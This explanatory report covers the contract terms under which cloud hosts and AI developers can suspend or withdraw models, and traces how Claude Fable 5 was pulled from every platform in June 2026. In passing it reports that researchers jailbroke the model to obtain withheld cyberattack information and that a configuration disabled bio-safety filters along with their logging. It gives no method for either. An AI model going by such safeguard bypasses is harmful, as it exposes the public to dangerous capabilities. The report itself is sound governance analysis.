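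A developer with access to the data can still miss a failed safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other problems of this type were now more likely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

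Still, Anthropic can discover most faults in Claude without seeing Bedrock's traffic. A fault that comes from training should also appear on Anthropic's own API, where Anthropic has far more to examine. Hosts can find problems too, as Amazon did when it discovered a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But a fault in AWS's inference software would appear only on Bedrock, where Anthropic can't see the traffic and AWS's reviewers are looking for abuse. The first sign might be a complaint from the insurer, and that complaint would have to go through the software firm and the aggregator before it reached AWS.

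## What do the published terms say about emergency suspension?

When the insurer's complaint reaches AWS or Anthropic, either company may want to cut off access quickly and will check whether its contract with the customer allows that. A suspension clause mainly protects the company that uses it. The clause doesn't oblige AWS to suspend a customer, but if AWS does so on a ground listed in the contract, the customer has little basis for a claim.

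In the insurer's case, the aggregator is the customer under these contracts because it holds the AWS account. The insurer would have to rely on its contract with the software firm.

### Who legally sells the model

The aggregator signed up with AWS, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude, and a customer accepts Anthropic's terms by using the model. The aggregator therefore has two contracts that could allow a suspension, one with AWS for the platform and one with Anthropic for Claude.

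AWS sells the Qwen models, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, on Bedrock. Customers must follow Alibaba's licence, but they buy from AWS, so if they lose access to Qwen they will normally deal only with AWS. A developer that sells its own model, however, can write its own grounds for suspension into the customer's contract.

A third possibility exists on Foundry, where a model's developer can sometimes enforce rules against a customer even though Microsoft is the seller. Microsoft's terms for xAI's Grok models make xAI a "third-party beneficiary" of the rules on acceptable use, which gives xAI this right. Meta and Black Forest Labs have the same right over the extra terms for their models. Microsoft's terms for Mistral's models don't name Mistral as a beneficiary.

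A right to enforce the contract could help xAI take a customer to court, but it is of little use in an emergency because Microsoft's terms don't let xAI suspend the customer's account. Black Forest Labs has stronger terms. If it reasonably suspects that one of the customer's users is breaking the rules, the customer must end that user's access immediately. The customer's licence also ends automatically if the customer breaches the terms, but the software keeps working until somebody blocks it.

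### Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock

In its Bedrock terms of 17 September, Anthropic (2024) reserved the right to "require that AWS suspend" a customer's access. Its March terms for Vertex AI used the same wording about Google (Anthropic, 2024). Under both contracts, the cloud company would carry out the suspension.

The Bedrock terms of 18 August 2025, which AWS still listed in June 2026, say instead that Anthropic "may suspend" access. Anthropic can suspend all of a customer's access or only part of it, if it reasonably believes or determines that:

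- there is a risk to, or an attack on, any of its services;
- the customer or one of its users is breaking the law, Anthropic's policies or its restrictions on use, such as the ban on building competing models;
- the law prohibits Anthropic from supplying the customer, or supplying it would become materially more expensive.

Anthropic can also suspend access if a vendor cuts it off from a service it needs to supply the customer.

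Anthropic seems to have replaced a contract written for Bedrock with its standard one, so the new wording probably doesn't mean that it gained a way to shut off models inside Bedrock. The 2025 text closely matches Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for customers who buy directly from Anthropic, which still had the same suspension clause in November 2026. The Bedrock version even lists "Anthropic API keys" among the services, though Bedrock customers don't need them. Anthropic seems to have left the details of hosting to its Service Specific Terms, in which it disclaimed responsibility for AWS's and Google's platforms.

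The older Bedrock terms described how a suspension works more accurately than the newer ones, which on their own could suggest that Anthropic can suspend an account there by itself. Neither version could bind AWS, because AWS isn't a party to Anthropic's contract with the customer. Any duty on AWS to obey Anthropic has to come from the contract between the two companies.

The older terms also described the notifications Anthropic received from AWS, which covered how much a customer used Claude and whether anyone had submitted harmful content, but did not include the content itself. The 2025 version leaves this out. In its Service Terms of May 2026, AWS still reserved the right to share information about a customer's use with the model's developer, without the customer's content. Such a notification could give Anthropic a reason to seek a suspension.

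Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to give a customer written notice of a suspension, which can be an email, but it doesn't promise to give that notice in advance. It also promises reasonable efforts to restore access as soon as reasonably possible after the cause is fixed, if it can be fixed. If the aggregator hadn't read the email yet, the software firm might first learn of the suspension from its own error messages.

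The terms exclude all liability for the consequences of such a suspension, including lost data and lost profits. If the insurer had to hire staff to process claims by hand, the aggregator couldn't recover that cost from Anthropic under this contract.

Anthropic can also terminate the contract, but it usually has to give 30 days' notice, so the suspension clause matters more in most emergencies. The notice period applies both when Anthropic has no particular reason and when the customer has committed a serious breach. A customer who fixes the breach within that time keeps the contract. Anthropic can terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes or determines that the law prohibits it from supplying the customer.

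### AWS's own powers

The AWS Customer Agreement, updated on 1 June 2026, allows suspension on broader grounds than Anthropic's terms. AWS can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to anyone else. It can also suspend a customer whose use could damage its systems, harm other customers, expose anyone to legal liability or be fraudulent, or a customer who seriously breaches the agreement, doesn't pay its bills or becomes insolvent.

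AWS can suspend any part of its services, so it could block the aggregator's use of Bedrock and leave its storage running. The customer still owes the fees AWS bills for the suspension period and gets no service credits (the discounts AWS gives for downtime). If AWS suspends a company's main account for non-payment, the other accounts grouped under it are suspended too.

These powers apply to a particular customer. To withdraw a service from everyone, AWS would look to section 1.5 of the agreement. AWS normally promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function of a generally available service that the customer is using. It doesn't have to give that notice if it needs to:

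- deal with an emergency, or a risk of harm to the services or to AWS;
- respond to a legal claim, or a loss of licence rights, over someone else's intellectual property;
- comply with the law.

In those cases, AWS promises only as much notice as is reasonably practicable.

The 12-month promise may not cover Claude. AWS's Service Terms classify other companies' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content". AWS could also argue that Bedrock keeps all its important functions even if it loses one of its many models. A customer that had built its whole business on that model would disagree, and the text supports either reading. If AWS is right, this clause doesn't require an emergency before it withdraws a model.

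AWS can also terminate a customer's agreement immediately if a technology supplier ends its relationship with AWS or requires AWS to change how it provides the technology. This seems to cover a demand by Anthropic that AWS withdraw Claude. But the clause ends the whole agreement, so the customer would lose its databases and websites along with the model. AWS would be unlikely to want to do that to thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

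AWS's Service Terms of August 2025 also had a procedure for removing illegal or infringing content, but it covered only the customer's own content, which under AWS's terms includes a model's answers but not the model. AWS usually gave the customer two business days to remove the content, and could act without warning in some cases.

Anthropic runs inference on Claude Platform on AWS, and customers there accept its standard commercial terms, so Anthropic can itself carry out a suspension under the "may suspend" wording. AWS may also discontinue the platform at any time, with prior notice only where practicable, and may suspend or end previews of new services at any time.

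### Google, Microsoft and the customer's duties

Anthropic's terms require customers who use Claude through Google to follow Google's policies as well as its own, so a breach of Google's policies can also give Anthropic a ground for suspension. According to Google Cloud's 2025 documentation on abuse monitoring, Google may first ask the customer for an explanation. It may then suspend or end access to Vertex AI, or to all of Google Cloud, if the customer doesn't deal with the problem or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

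Microsoft can retire a model in Foundry for all customers on shortened notice if the model has "compliance or security issues". This emergency retirement policy covers both the models Microsoft sells and those from partners. It is much closer to a model withdrawal than anything in Anthropic's suspension clause, but it appears in technical documentation, which refers customers to the Azure terms for details.

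All these clauses permit a developer or host to act, but none sets a deadline. Customers, however, must immediately suspend a user under AWS's agreement if they learn that the user has caused a violation. Cohere, which sells its own models on Bedrock, requires customers to report a user's breach and follow its instructions, which can include restricting the user's access. If the software firm were using Claude to write malware, the aggregator would have to suspend the firm as soon as it found out, while AWS and Anthropic could choose whether to act.

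### Retirement dates and emergency exceptions

Developers and hosts publish retirement dates to give customers time to test a replacement, and these dates can look like a guarantee that the model will stay available.

AWS's Bedrock documentation page for Claude Fable 5 lists the model's end of life as no sooner than 9 June 2027, one year after launch. AWS also promises to announce the retirement at least six months in advance. Yet Fable 5 became unavailable on every platform in June 2026, the month it launched.

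On a narrow reading, that didn't break the promise, because end of life means permanent removal and Fable 5 came back. A permanent emergency withdrawal would be harder to reconcile with AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the policy for models launched before 7 September 2026. It promises at least 12 months on Bedrock and has no exception for safety. But a customer would probably get little from suing, because AWS's main agreement excludes liability for unavailable services and disclaims any warranty that other companies' content will be uninterrupted.

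AWS can also retire a model sooner than its general promise suggests. Under the same policy, a model spends at least six months in the "Legacy" state, still working but due for retirement. In the policy's list of models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered that state in the Mumbai and London regions on 10 October 2026 and reached end of life on 13 November, 34 days later. AWS gives no reason in the list. The dates may replace an earlier schedule, but a customer that relied only on the six-month rule could have lost the model sooner than it expected.

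AWS changed its approach for newer models. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, with no minimum period on Bedrock. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives another OpenAI model on Bedrock a fixed date instead, so two models from one developer can have different terms.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Specialised versions get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. If OpenAI has to move faster, it promises as much notice as reasonably possible.

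| Model and platform | Earliest planned retirement | Normal notice | Emergency exception in the retirement policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | 9 June 2027 | At least 6 months | None |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | 8 September 2027 | At least 6 months | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock | No minimum date on Bedrock | OpenAI's notice period | Safety or compliance |
| OpenAI's generally available models on its own API | No general minimum | At least 6 months | Safety or compliance |
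| Generally available models in Foundry | Usually 18 months after launch | At least 60 days | Compliance or security |

Other hosts may have to pass a developer's shorter timetable on to customers. Databricks, a data company that offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns that these partners might retire a model before Databricks' own transition period ends.

An ordinary retirement could also leave some customers with access to the model. AWS lets customers keep using a retired model if they have a private arrangement with the model's developer. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Anyone who wanted to stop a dangerous model completely would have to end those arrangements as well.

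In Foundry, retirement may replace the model without stopping the agent. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it automatically moved customers' standard deployments to GPT-5.1. If a customer turns automatic upgrades off, its deployment stops working at retirement. Customers with reserved capacity have to move their deployments themselves. Microsoft's policy doesn't specify whether an emergency retirement would also trigger an automatic upgrade. A customer that would rather have its agent stop than run on an untested model should check its upgrade setting in advance.

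### Four emergencies

The table shows how the terms apply to four kinds of emergency. The last column covers OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement policies, which deal with models rather than individual customers.

| What has happened | Anthropic's Bedrock terms | AWS Customer Agreement | OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer breaks the rules | Clear ground to suspend | Clear ground to suspend | Not designed for this |
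| The law forbids supply | Clear ground to suspend or terminate | Clear ground to discontinue or terminate | Both cover compliance |
| The service is under attack | Clear ground to suspend | Clear if the attack uses the customer's account; otherwise the emergency exception | Microsoft's covers a security flaw in the model |
| The model is dangerous but every customer behaves | No clear ground | Arguable grounds | OpenAI's clearly covers safety; Microsoft's may |

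**A customer breaks the rules.** Suppose another client of the software firm uses Claude to write malware. Anthropic's terms cover violations by the customer's users, so Anthropic has grounds to suspend the aggregator even if the aggregator knew nothing about it. AWS does too, because its agreement holds customers responsible for what their users do. Neither company needs proof, since Anthropic can act on a reasonable belief and AWS on a reasonable determination. The insurer would lose access too, and the terms offer it no separate protection.

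If the law forbids supplying a customer, both companies can act immediately, but AWS has slightly more freedom. Anthropic must reasonably believe that the law prohibits it from supplying the customer. AWS can terminate to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A government request that cites no law and comes without a formal order could therefore be enough for AWS, but might not be for Anthropic.

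**The service is under attack.** Anthropic's wording covers this case and doesn't require the customer to be at fault. AWS can suspend an account that an attacker is using, even if it belongs to a victim, because customers are responsible for activity under their accounts whether or not they authorised it. This lets AWS stop someone using an aggregator's stolen key without first finding out who was careless, though the suspension may seem harsh to the aggregator. If the attack doesn't come through a customer's account, AWS can rely on the emergency exception in section 1.5.

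**The model is dangerous.** The faulty claims agent from earlier accepts any repair estimate laid out in a certain way. The insurer, software firm and aggregator have all followed the rules, and no law forbids Anthropic from supplying Claude. Anthropic's terms mention a risk to its services, but here the service itself endangers someone else. Anthropic could argue that a known flaw attracts attackers and so puts the service at risk. That argument is plausible for a flaw that helps people break into computers, but hard to justify for a model that is merely bad at checking estimates.

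The other grounds fit no better. Some drivers may learn about the flaw and submit forged estimates, which would violate the contract if they count as users under it. But that would justify suspending only the insurer accounts used for the fraud, and every other insurer would still have the faulty model. Anthropic could argue that compensation claims would make the service materially more expensive to provide, but it would have to show why, since the terms already exclude much of its liability. It could also terminate each contract without needing a reason, but the termination would take effect only after 30 days.

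AWS's terms give it more grounds for suspension. It can suspend a customer whose use could expose AWS or a third party to liability, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. That might cover an insurer that underpays honest drivers because of a faulty model. But AWS would have to judge each customer's use separately, which is awkward when the fault affects everyone. The emergency exception in section 1.5 suits a general withdrawal better, if "emergency" includes harm to people outside AWS. However, the words that follow mention harm to the services or to AWS, and AWS could take that to mean that harm to outsiders doesn't count.

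The missing ground may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee that any particular model will stay available. It supplies its services "as available" and doesn't promise uninterrupted use. If Anthropic withdrew a dangerous model without a listed ground, a customer would struggle to show that it had broken a promise. Anthropic excludes all liability only for suspensions on the listed grounds, but a general limit would still rule out claims for lost profits and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer whose negotiated contract guarantees availability could be in a stronger position.

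Even so, a clear ground for suspension would help. Without one, a company considering cutting off thousands of well-behaved customers may lose time while its lawyers argue over whether a bad model is a "risk to" the service. Anthropic could fix this by also allowing suspension on a reasonable belief that the model itself could cause serious harm. On Bedrock, OpenAI's safety exception already applies to GPT-6.1 Sol, but Claude's terms there have no equivalent.

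## Can a host keep running a model that its developer wants stopped?

The contract between AWS and Anthropic determines whether AWS must stop a Claude model when Anthropic asks. A customer can read its own contracts with the two companies but not this one, and agreements of this kind are mostly secret.

Suppose OpenAI discovers that one of its models gives working instructions for a nerve agent. It asks Microsoft to withdraw the model from Foundry, and Microsoft refuses. Whether Microsoft could carry on depends on whether it has a legal right to, whether it can physically run the model without OpenAI, and whether it has a reason to want to. A host could meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, it could hold a copy of a model that it has no right to use, or have a right that it would be foolish to exercise.

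| Model and platform | Right to continue | Ability to continue | Reason to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Licence through 2032, with no publicly known recall clause | Yes | Sales, set against a much larger partnership |
| Claude on Bedrock | Unknown, because the contract is secret | Yes | Sales, set against a much larger partnership |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Unknown, because the contract is secret | Only if AWS took the weights from Anthropic's systems | Very little |
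| Qwen models on Bedrock | Yes, under a public licence | Yes | Ordinary sales |

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

In October 2025, Microsoft announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products under the companies' agreement would run through 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). It also kept its rights to model weights and inference code, the software that runs a model.

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that kept the 2032 date but made the licence non-exclusive. OpenAI can therefore offer its products through other clouds, but Microsoft can still use the models in all the ways it could before.

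Neither announcement mentions a right for OpenAI to recall a model, though the full contract may contain one. Without that right, OpenAI could ask Microsoft to stop serving a model but probably couldn't force it to, because a company that grants a paid licence for a fixed term normally can't take it back early unless the other side breaks the contract.

Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights now extend to models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If the contract makes those guardrails a condition of the licence, OpenAI could argue that Microsoft has no right to run a model without them. But Microsoft's announcement didn't explain who decides what is appropriate, and the phrase seems to cover only post-AGI models. The October terms also require an independent panel to verify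 any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The phrase probably wouldn't cover a dangerous model released before then.

OpenAI might instead try to reclassify the withdrawn model as one for internal use only. The October agreement treats such models as research, and Microsoft's rights to research expire sooner. But those rights last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first, so reclassifying the model wouldn't help OpenAI in an emergency today.

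In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights, people and computers to continue if OpenAI disappeared. He said this after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff had threatened to leave. Nadella was reassuring customers about a collapse, which differs from overruling a developer that wants its model stopped. Altman returned within days, so nobody had to test the claim.

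### A safety board that meets before release

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint body for safety decisions, which Microsoft (2023) described to the British government as the Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably includes building it into a Microsoft product. Reviewers try to find out what the model can do, and the models they examined included GPT-4.

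Microsoft's account describes the board's job as checking models before they are released. It doesn't mention a power to withdraw a model that customers are already using, or explain what happens if the two companies disagree.

Even the check before release may have failed. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their account of a 2022 test in which Microsoft quietly gave Bing users in India access to GPT-4. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

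Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* reported evidence, spotted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that Microsoft had tested its Bing chatbot in India in late 2022 and run into serious problems. Much later, in June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had run the test without going through the board. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model.

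If The New Yorker's account is right, this is the closest known case to a host running a model over its developer's objection. Microsoft had a copy of an unreleased model and let the public use it against OpenAI's advice. But it isn't clear that OpenAI ever went further and formally demanded that Microsoft stop. OpenAI also warned Microsoft to go slowly with Bing's chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times, an Indian news site, but Microsoft launched it anyway in February 2023.

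### What Anthropic has disclosed

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish many of their important contracts. Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, so its filing was a chance to learn what it had agreed with the cloud providers.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) goes through the filing's 33 exhibits. They include a chip lease, two office leases, and five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom. None of the exhibits Rijo lists is an agreement to offer Claude on a cloud platform. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's money.

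Under US rules, a company can usually leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends on them substantially. Anthropic may have decided that its hosting agreements qualify for this exception. That would be slightly surprising, since cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). But that figure covers several clouds, and Anthropic may not consider itself dependent on any one of them.

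Anthropic plans to "establish direct contractual relationships with our customers" and pay each cloud company a fee, according to a passage from the prospectus quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). This fits AWS's terms, which name Anthropic as the seller of Claude on Bedrock.

Anthropic probably has a better argument against AWS than OpenAI has against Microsoft, because Anthropic is the seller of its models on AWS, while Microsoft sells OpenAI's models itself, under its own licence. If Anthropic stopped selling a model and AWS kept serving it, AWS would be supplying another company's product after the seller had withdrawn it. However, AWS may have negotiated a minimum period of availability for each Claude model, which outsiders can't check.

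Anthropic's old customer terms for Bedrock, as they stood in 2024, included a right to "require that AWS suspend" a customer, which suggests that AWS had agreed to act on such requests. But that right applied to individual customers, and it doesn't show that Anthropic could require AWS to withdraw a model from everyone.

Every host stopped serving Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but their compliance doesn't show whether a contract with Anthropic required them to stop.

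### When developers and hosts have differed

A model can stay available from a host after its developer has closed its own door, and this happens fairly often.

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. Microsoft said nothing had changed for its Azure customers there. Eligible companies that lost access through OpenAI could still use its models through Azure, which ran them in data centres outside China.

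Retirement dates also differ between developers and hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own API in February 2026, but AWS kept the model running in its Mumbai and London regions until 13 November, almost nine months later.

These cases don't show hosts defying developers. OpenAI was enforcing its own list of supported countries, and isn't known to have asked Microsoft to do the same. Anthropic publishes the hosts' different retirement arrangements in its documentation, so it evidently accepts them. A host that keeps an old model running helps customers who need more time to move, and the developer may welcome the income.

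The cases are still relevant to an emergency because hosts are used to keeping models that the developer has dropped. The developer has to make clear to the host that this isn't a routine retirement, for which the host can pick its own date.

### Running a model without its developer

It is physically easy for a host to keep running a model on a service it operates. Microsoft wouldn't have to build anything to keep an OpenAI model running in Foundry after OpenAI objected.

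Very few of a host's employees need access to a model's weights to keep it running. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that only a few teams at Microsoft could see OpenAI's code and model weights, according to Lokmat Times. AWS designed Bedrock to prevent staff from logging in to the machines at all. These restrictions make it harder for an employee to steal a model, but they don't prevent the company from continuing to run it.

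Repairing the model would be harder than keeping it running. If the developer has found a dangerous flaw and won't help, the host can put filters around the model, but it may not understand the flaw well enough to catch every case. Microsoft is better placed than most hosts because its rights under the October 2025 agreement also cover the code for fine-tuning OpenAI's models. A host in such a dispute could keep the service running for a long time but end up with a worse product than the developer would have supplied.

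In a developer-operated service, by contrast, the host doesn't control the software that runs the model. If Anthropic shut down Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon couldn't restart it without first obtaining the weights. Where inference runs on Amazon's hardware, the weights are physically inside Amazon's buildings, but that leaves open whether Amazon could take them.

In 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked Anthropic a version of this question. Anthropic had promised to protect its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3, which includes security against theft of the weights. Habryka doubted that it could protect the models from the companies that own the data centres. Anthropic replied that it applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else.

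Habryka then asked whether Google, Microsoft or Amazon could extract the weights if senior executives backed the attempt. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, answered that a policy update on 14 May had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats Anthropic was promising to stop. Habryka took this to mean that executives at a cloud company count as sophisticated insiders, so the promise doesn't cover them. Habryka also guessed that Anthropic thinks such a theft would very likely be caught. Anthropic hasn't confirmed either point.

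It is uncertain whether a determined cloud company could physically take a model from a service that Anthropic operates, but doing so would be much more drastic than ignoring a request to stop. Amazon would have to break into its own customer's systems, copy the most valuable thing there and offer it to the public, where Anthropic would see it immediately. It's hard to imagine a commercial dispute that would make this worthwhile. Microsoft doesn't have the machines that run the version of Claude in Foundry hosted only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

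### The money on both sides

Hosts earn a lot from these models, which might give them a reason to keep running one that its developer wants stopped. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of the company's total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

But much of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft consists of OpenAI paying Microsoft. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also held a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, then worth about $135 billion. Keeping one model online for a few more weeks would bring in very little by comparison, and if Microsoft stopped the model, many of its customers would switch to another one in Foundry. If Microsoft kept it running and someone used it to hurt people, Microsoft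 would have to explain why it had ignored a warning from the company that built it.

Amazon has similar reasons to cooperate. Its stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in April, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Rijo puts Anthropic's minimum commitments at $114.5 billion to Google Cloud and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, both running to 2033. All three hosts also sell their own models, so a customer who loses access to Claude may stay with the host.

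A refusal is more plausible when the host doubts there is an emergency. A developer might describe a minor flaw as a serious danger, or might want customers to move to its own API, where it earns more. OpenAI would have this motive in Foundry, since Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI. If a model were withdrawn there, Microsoft would lose sales and OpenAI would lose almost nothing, so Microsoft could reasonably ask for evidence before agreeing. A host might also hesitate if a hospital or government department relied on the model and had no replacement ready.

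Money may affect the developer's decision more than the host's. Cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic would now lose much more revenue by asking the hosts to stop a popular model. Rijo found in the exhibits that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The targets are secret, but a long withdrawal would make any revenue target harder to reach. Anthropic might therefore wait for stronger evidence before asking anyone to stop, and no outsider would know about the delay.

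The cloud companies can't use their shares to overrule a decision to withdraw a model. Holders of Anthropic's non-voting stock are mainly "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose most of the board, and after the listing the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Amazon and Google could still object or delay offering more funding.

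### Models that the developer has given away

All of this assumes that the developer kept some control when it handed over the weights. The developer of an open-weight model gave up that control when it released the weights for anyone to download.

AWS sells several of Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock and links to their public download pages for the licence terms. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission. AWS therefore doesn't need Alibaba's consent or help to keep serving them.

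If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in one of these models, it could publish a warning and a corrected version. It could also delete the original from its download page, but that wouldn't affect the copies people already had. AWS could keep running the original without breaching the licence.

Some open-weight licences are stricter. Meta can terminate its licence for the Llama models if the licensee breaks the conditions, which gives Meta some legal power over a host. But a host that has followed the conditions keeps its licence even if Meta later decides the model is unsafe.

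OpenAI can shorten the usual notice period for GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock for safety reasons, but it can't recall the open-weight models it has released, which AWS also offers there. Its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft allows it to release more open-weight models if they meet "capability criteria", which Microsoft didn't specify.

AWS is the only company that can withdraw an open-weight model from Bedrock. It might well do so after a credible warning, to protect its reputation and legal position. Even then, customers could keep running their own copies.

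## How did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 pass through the platforms?

In June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, and AWS announced the withdrawal the same evening. AWS complied even though it had its own copy of Fable 5 and could have kept running it. Several of the companies involved put times on their notices, so outsiders can trace the withdrawal from Anthropic to the hosts, and then to the software firms and aggregators that depend on them.

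### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. AWS offered Fable 5 through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, offered it too. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of customers who already had an earlier Mythos model.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior US officials. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon researchers had jailbroken the model, using a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold.

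Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, later wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or "de-deploy the model" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026).

The government then turned to export controls. At 5:21pm Eastern Time (ET), Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to the two models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came from the Commerce Department, a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

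Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, although the government's order was aimed only at foreign nationals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Cloud hosting would have made such a check even harder, because AWS often can't tell which person is behind a request to Bedrock. Blocking accounts by country wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so the only quick option the companies had was to disable the models entirely.

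### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50pm ET, about three and a half hours after the order arrived. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copies the notice, which covered Anthropic's Claude website and its API.

But at 9:01pm the programmer Simon Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 on the website and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. To find out when the model would stop answering, he set up a script that sent it "hi" through Anthropic's API about once a minute. The 36th attempt got a reply just before 9:58pm, and the next, a minute later, returned an error.

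AWS posted its own notice at 9:26pm, about half an hour before Willison lost access. It told customers that Anthropic had "asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). The wording fits how Bedrock works, since Anthropic can't cut off access there itself. AWS added that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, weren't affected.

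AWS attached the notice to its Northern Virginia region, although the withdrawal applied everywhere. Two days earlier, Fable 5 had also been active in the Stockholm region, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A customer whose alerts covered only Stockholm might have missed the notice and learned about the withdrawal when its software failed.

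It isn't clear whether Fable 5 stopped first on Bedrock or on Anthropic's API. Willison recorded an actual cut-off 69 minutes after Anthropic's announcement, though only for one account. AWS's time is for its announcement, which may have come before or after the model stopped on Bedrock.

The timing is even less certain at the other two hosts. Google operated the Claude service on its platform, so it had to act too. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but not its removal, even though Google uses the same page to announce that its own older models are no longer available.

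Microsoft didn't add a notice to its post announcing Fable 5 in Foundry either. It may not have had to do anything to the model itself, because Anthropic runs Claude in Foundry and could switch Fable 5 off there without Microsoft's help. The same is true of Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS's notice didn't list among the affected services. The main evidence that the withdrawal reached Google Cloud and Foundry comes from Anthropic, which announced that it was disabling the models for all its customers and later promised to re-enable access on both platforms. This is good evidence, but it doesn't show how quickly the withdrawal reached them.

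Four hours and 38 minutes passed between the order and Willison's first error. Anthropic can almost certainly stop a model faster than that. Once Anthropic acted on the order, Willison's access ended within about a minute, so most of the delay probably went into reading the order, deciding what to do and telling the hosts. Officials had been asking for a withdrawal earlier that day, and without that warning the same steps might take longer.

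A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had given the company 90 minutes to pull the model. Fortune doesn't report when the 90 minutes started. If they started when the order arrived, Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours.

### The companies that had built on Fable

The model no longer worked in products made by the hosts' customers. What users of those products saw depended on how each company had written its software.

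On 12 June, GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement for Fable 5, saying that it had suspended the model across all Copilot products and pointing users to other Claude models that still worked. Vercel and Netlify, two web-hosting companies, each run an aggregator called AI Gateway. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced a suspension for all users and said the company didn't know "if or when" the model would return.

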